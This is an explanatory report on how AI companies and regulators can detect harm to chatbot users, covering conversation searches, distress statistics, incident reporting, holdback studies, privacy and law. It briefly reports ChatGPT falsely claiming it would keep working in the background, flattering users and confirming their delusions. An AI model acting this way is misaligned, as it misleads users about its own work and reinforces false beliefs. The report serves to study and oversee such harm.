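The result matters more now that outsiders can use the tool. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, run their own studies through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). An outside privacy audit did not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations before a study begins. Ending the programme over this risk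 would be a loss, because outsiders have few other ways to check what a company says about harm to its users.

### Searching for unhappy users

To search for unknown failures, OpenAI has language models examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse, as Sheahan described in January 2026.

A user's reaction can reveal harm that isn't evident from the reply. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and after running it the user reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might well have approved it. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it couldn't do.

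Sheahan found that the method reproduced known differences between models from the text of conversations alone, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. Sheahan also tested the method on a set of examples labelled by human experts, where newer judging models were better at finding real problems and estimating how serious they were. The year-old o1 did worst of the three models compared, so a company might find more problems by searching the same conversations again with a better judge.

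Violations of OpenAI's rules were about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood got worse, but most violations could still be in other conversations. If mood worsened in 50,000 of a million conversations, and 4% of those contained a violation compared with 2% of the rest, searching only those 50,000 would cover 2,000 violations and miss 19,000. The method is therefore a good way to discover kinds of failure, but not to estimate how many failures there are.

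The search also works only if users react badly, even if they don't know why, so, like ratings, it would probably miss many people who were pleased to have a false belief confirmed.

### Counting people in distress

A company that already knows which signs it is looking for can try to count them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

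| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Sam Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would mean that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one category.

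OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people who are in crisis and 999 who aren't. The company would report a rate of 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. If a new version of the classifier wrongly flagged two in 1,000, the reported rate would rise to 0.29% even though no more users were in crisis.

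OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65–80%. That is a large improvement if the measurements are right, but its clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, an account of a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, includes newer test results but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI has said that any new estimates of users in distress might not be comparable with the old ones. It could make the comparison possible by running the old and new classifiers together for a while and publishing both results.

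### Reports from users and their families

All of these searches can find harm only if the company runs them and the conversations contain evidence of it. A husband may know that his wife has stopped seeing her friends, even if she has never mentioned it to the chatbot.

Dai and colleagues propose a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product could report a problem. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. A report could cover weeks of use, for example that a chatbot keeps calling someone's partner a "chosen one". Li and colleagues also want people to be able to report a sequence of exchanges, so that nobody has to identify one offending sentence.

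Reports could reveal harm that users don't recognise and ratings tend to miss, because someone other than the user who liked the answer can make them. But somebody has to notice the harm, so there may be no reports if an assistant slowly weakens a skill that nobody else sees the user practise.

Dai and colleagues base their approach partly on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Officials look for problems that people report more often than expected after a particular vaccine. After Covid-19 vaccination began, doctors began to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later used the reports to show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. If officials had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start, they might have found this sooner. A chatbot that harms mainly teenagers could likewise go unnoticed if reports don't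 record age.

Collecting complaints alone achieves less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that came from analysing them together.

Several public databases track AI incidents, but they mostly collect news stories. Rao and colleagues write that each database uses its own criteria and that participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour. One participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". The databases may therefore miss mild failures, even those that affect far more people than the spectacular failures they record.

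Dai and colleagues think a similar bias in social media helps explain why OpenAI responded more decisively to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 than to users' delusions. The flattery was funny, and likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of complaints, whereas the delusions came to light in long personal posts on Reddit. Dai and colleagues admit that the flattery was also easier to fix.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. If OpenAI ran it, the company could check a report against its own data and change the model, but it could also ignore the report. An outside body would see only what people sent it and would have to pressure the company through the press or the courts. When Dai and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public reporting system in mainstream use for AI.

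### When one complaint is unusually common

Suppose such a system existed and 40 people had reported becoming dependent on a particular assistant. This figure alone is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many other people became dependent and said nothing. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. One of their standard tools is *disproportionality analysis*, which tests whether a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio:

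PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)].

For the product in question, *a* is the number of reports that mention the problem and *b* is the number that don't. The corresponding counts for all other products are *c* and *d*.

If 40 of 2,000 reports on one assistant mention dependence (2%), compared with 50 of 10,000 reports on other assistants (0.5%), the ratio of the two shares is 4. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

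Publicity is a much more likely one. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about people who became dependent on this assistant, and 60 readers who had the same experience months ago now report it. The count rises to 100 of 2,060 reports, or 4.9%, and the ratio rises to 9.7, even though nobody else has become dependent. Because the story named only this assistant, reports on the others haven't changed. An analyst can partly correct for this by looking only at reports from before the story, or by checking when each person says the problem began.

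The ratio can also be too low. If the assistant had a long outage and 2,000 people complained about it, dependence would account for only 40 of 4,000 reports, and the ratio would drop to 2. If the assistant caused four times as much of every kind of harm as its competitors, each kind would still make up its usual share of the reports, so every ratio would be 1.

Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk. This approach would be useful for chatbots, where it is often hard to know which of many possible harms deserves an expensive study.

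### Coincidence and self-selection

Some users of any popular product will come to harm, whether or not the product caused it. Suppose that three in every 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among a chatbot's 100 million users, we should then expect 30,000 new cases a year, or nearly 600 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mind. Many of those people will have used it in the days before they became ill, because they use it most days, and some will have talked to it about their delusions.

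The transcripts can be disturbing, and they can show that a chatbot behaved badly. But to show that it made more people ill, we need to know how many would have become ill without it. Nobody has that figure for OpenAI's 0.07%. Comparing the 0.07% with the rate in the general population would not help much, because a classifier reading chats doesn't measure the same thing as a doctor making a diagnosis.

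A company already has the data to compare heavy users with light users, but heavy users can be lonelier on average even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may use it more. Suppose that 1,000 of 4,000 users are lonely, and that 20% of the lonely users and 5% of the others use the chatbot heavily. Then 200 of the 350 heavy users (57%) would be lonely, compared with 22% of the light users.

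Measuring loneliness at the start, as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, only partly helps show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, because a later event such as a divorce could increase both someone's use and their loneliness.

People also choose between versions. The subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o after GPT-5 appeared did so because they preferred it. If they turned out to be more dependent than GPT-5 users, their dependence might have led them to stay rather than resulted from using GPT-4o.

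### Holdback groups and staggered releases

A holdback group avoids this problem because the company chooses at random who stays on the old version. The mathematics tutor's developer needed only about 1,000 pupils in each group, because every pupil had an exam mark and the difference was fairly large. Detecting a rare harm requires far more people.

Suppose that one in 10,000 users suffers a serious mental health crisis over six months with the old version, and two in 10,000 do with the new one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

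*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000. Even with groups that large, the company would expect only about 24 crises in one and 47 in the other.

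The calculation assumes that somebody records every crisis and that few people suffer one for other reasons. If either assumption fails, the groups have to be larger:

| Rates compared | Share of cases recorded | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | All | 235,000 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | Half | 470,000 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | One in ten | 2.35 million |
| 10 and 11 in 10,000 | All | 1.6 million |

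The new version causes one extra crisis for every 10,000 people in both the first and last rows. The harm is harder to detect in the last row only because ten other people in every 10,000 would have had a crisis anyway.

The largest companies have enough users for a study of this size. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a holdback group of 235,000 would be less than 0.03% of them. A start-up with 50,000 users couldn't run such a study and might have to rely on what larger companies publish.

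The company has to analyse people by the version it gave them, even if they later stop using it. If the new version drives some people away after a crisis, comparing only those who remain would make that version look safer than it is. The company should also decide beforehand which harms to test for. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the new version does no harm.

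Holdback groups raise ethical problems. If the new version is safer, as psychiatrists thought GPT-5 was compared with GPT-4o, the company is withholding protection from the people it keeps on the old one. A more harmful new version hurts everyone else while the company collects data for the comparison. The researchers who tested the heart drugs stopped giving two of them when too many patients died, and a company could similarly have an independent committee review the results as they come in. Holdback groups also cost money, because the company has to keep an old model running for months.

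A *staggered release* is a cheaper design that avoids keeping anyone on the old version for long. Companies often release an update gradually anyway, and if they choose the order at random, the people who are still waiting serve as the comparison. In this invented example, group A gets the update on 1 March and group B gets it on 1 May:

| Crises per 100,000 users | January–February | March–April | May–June |
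|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Group B | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Crises rose in both groups in March and April, perhaps because of university examinations. A company that had released the update to everyone on 1 March would have seen a rise from 10 to 14 and might have blamed the update for all of it. Comparing the groups shows that the update accounts for two of the extra four. When group B also gets the update, the gap disappears, as we would expect if the update caused it and acted quickly.

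The weakness of this design is that group B waits only two months for the update. If the harm takes six months to develop, group B will have had the update for four months by the time the harm appears in group A. The company could still compare the two groups, but the difference would be smaller and need larger groups to detect. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to everyone over two days, which was far too quick for this kind of comparison to reveal a slow-developing harm.

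### Linking conversations to the rest of life

All of these designs require measuring the outcome in the same way in both groups. Using a classifier to count signs of crisis in the conversations would be easiest, but the new version might change what people say as well as how they are doing. If people find it easier to confide in, they may mention suicidal thoughts that they kept from the old version. The classifier would then record more people in crisis, even if the new version had helped them.

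Hospital admissions, prescriptions and school marks don't have this problem, because someone outside the product records them. But using them means matching each person's records to their use of the assistant, and few people would want an AI company to have their medical history as well as their private conversations.

A company could compare hospital admissions between versions of an assistant without holding the hospital records itself. It could send a public health agency a list of participants and the version each one had, and the agency could match the list to hospital records and return only totals, such as 24 admissions in one group and 47 in the other. The company wouldn't learn who had been ill, and the agency wouldn't see any conversations. The agency would learn who used the assistant, though, which may be sensitive for a companion or therapy app. It would also have to withhold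 very small totals, since one admission among the users in a village could identify someone.

Li and colleagues call for consent, limited retention, secure access and no more data than the study needs. They warn that monitoring for harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance or for building a comprehensive psychological profile of each user. Skumanich and Kim propose an approach that avoids tracking individuals, which would rule out linking people's use to later illness or exam results.

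Requiring consent makes a rare harm harder to study. If 5% of users agree to the linkage, a company that needs 470,000 participants would have to ask 9.4 million people. Those who agree may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse. If the company assigns versions at random after people agree, the comparison remains fair, but the result may not apply to everyone else. Someone having a psychotic episode may not be able to give meaningful consent, so researchers should ask people before they fall ill. For the mathematics tutor, parents would usually have to agree, and schools would have to release the marks.

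A company that changes its product for hundreds of millions of people without asking them arguably shouldn't need special permission to randomly assign who gets the change, so that it can find out whether the change hurts them. A release without a comparison group is also an experiment, but nobody can learn much from it. The case for access to medical records without special permission is weaker, because people who accept that an app will change haven't agreed to let anyone look up their diagnoses.

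### Gaps in current monitoring

The experts NIST consulted described a field still far from studies like these. Rao and colleagues found no accepted standards for monitoring methods, and participants said it was often unclear how to respond when monitoring revealed something unusual. Some measurements require tracking a system for a long time, which means more record-keeping and a longer wait for results. One participant said a field study could take months to get approved even if it was exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

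There were especially many gaps in *human factors*, NIST's term for how people and a system affect each other. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use AI, how to monitor for sycophancy, and who the users are, since a system that is fine for doctors may not be fine for children. People tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so surveys were not a promising way to find out. These questions took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected them.

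Participants also said companies have weak incentives to find and disclose harm. Disclosing an incident may expose a company to lawsuits and help its competitors, and a company that finds no incidents has none to disclose. Monitoring is also expensive, and customers may not pay for it. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who ask how an incident report could capture a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

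NIST recorded what participants said and what 87 papers contained, but didn't inspect what companies do. Some companies may already follow users for months or keep holdback groups without saying so. Both Clio and OpenAI's search for unknown failures were in use before the public heard of them. But outsiders can't use or check the results of any long comparisons that companies run in private.

### What the law requires

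Most of the new legal duties concern serious incidents, not slow changes in users. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or mark examinations, to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Providers will also have to report a serious incident once they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). General-purpose chatbots usually don't count as high-risk, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

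Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), allows 72 hours. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition wouldn't cover a gradual harm such as 50,000 people each slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

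A separate California law on companion chatbots comes closer. It requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not show what happened to those users afterwards.

Rules for medical devices are older and stricter. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if it hasn't yet established the cause. The EU requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor each device after it goes on sale, and to keep monitoring it for as long as people use it. These rules apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, but generally not to an ordinary AI assistant, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.
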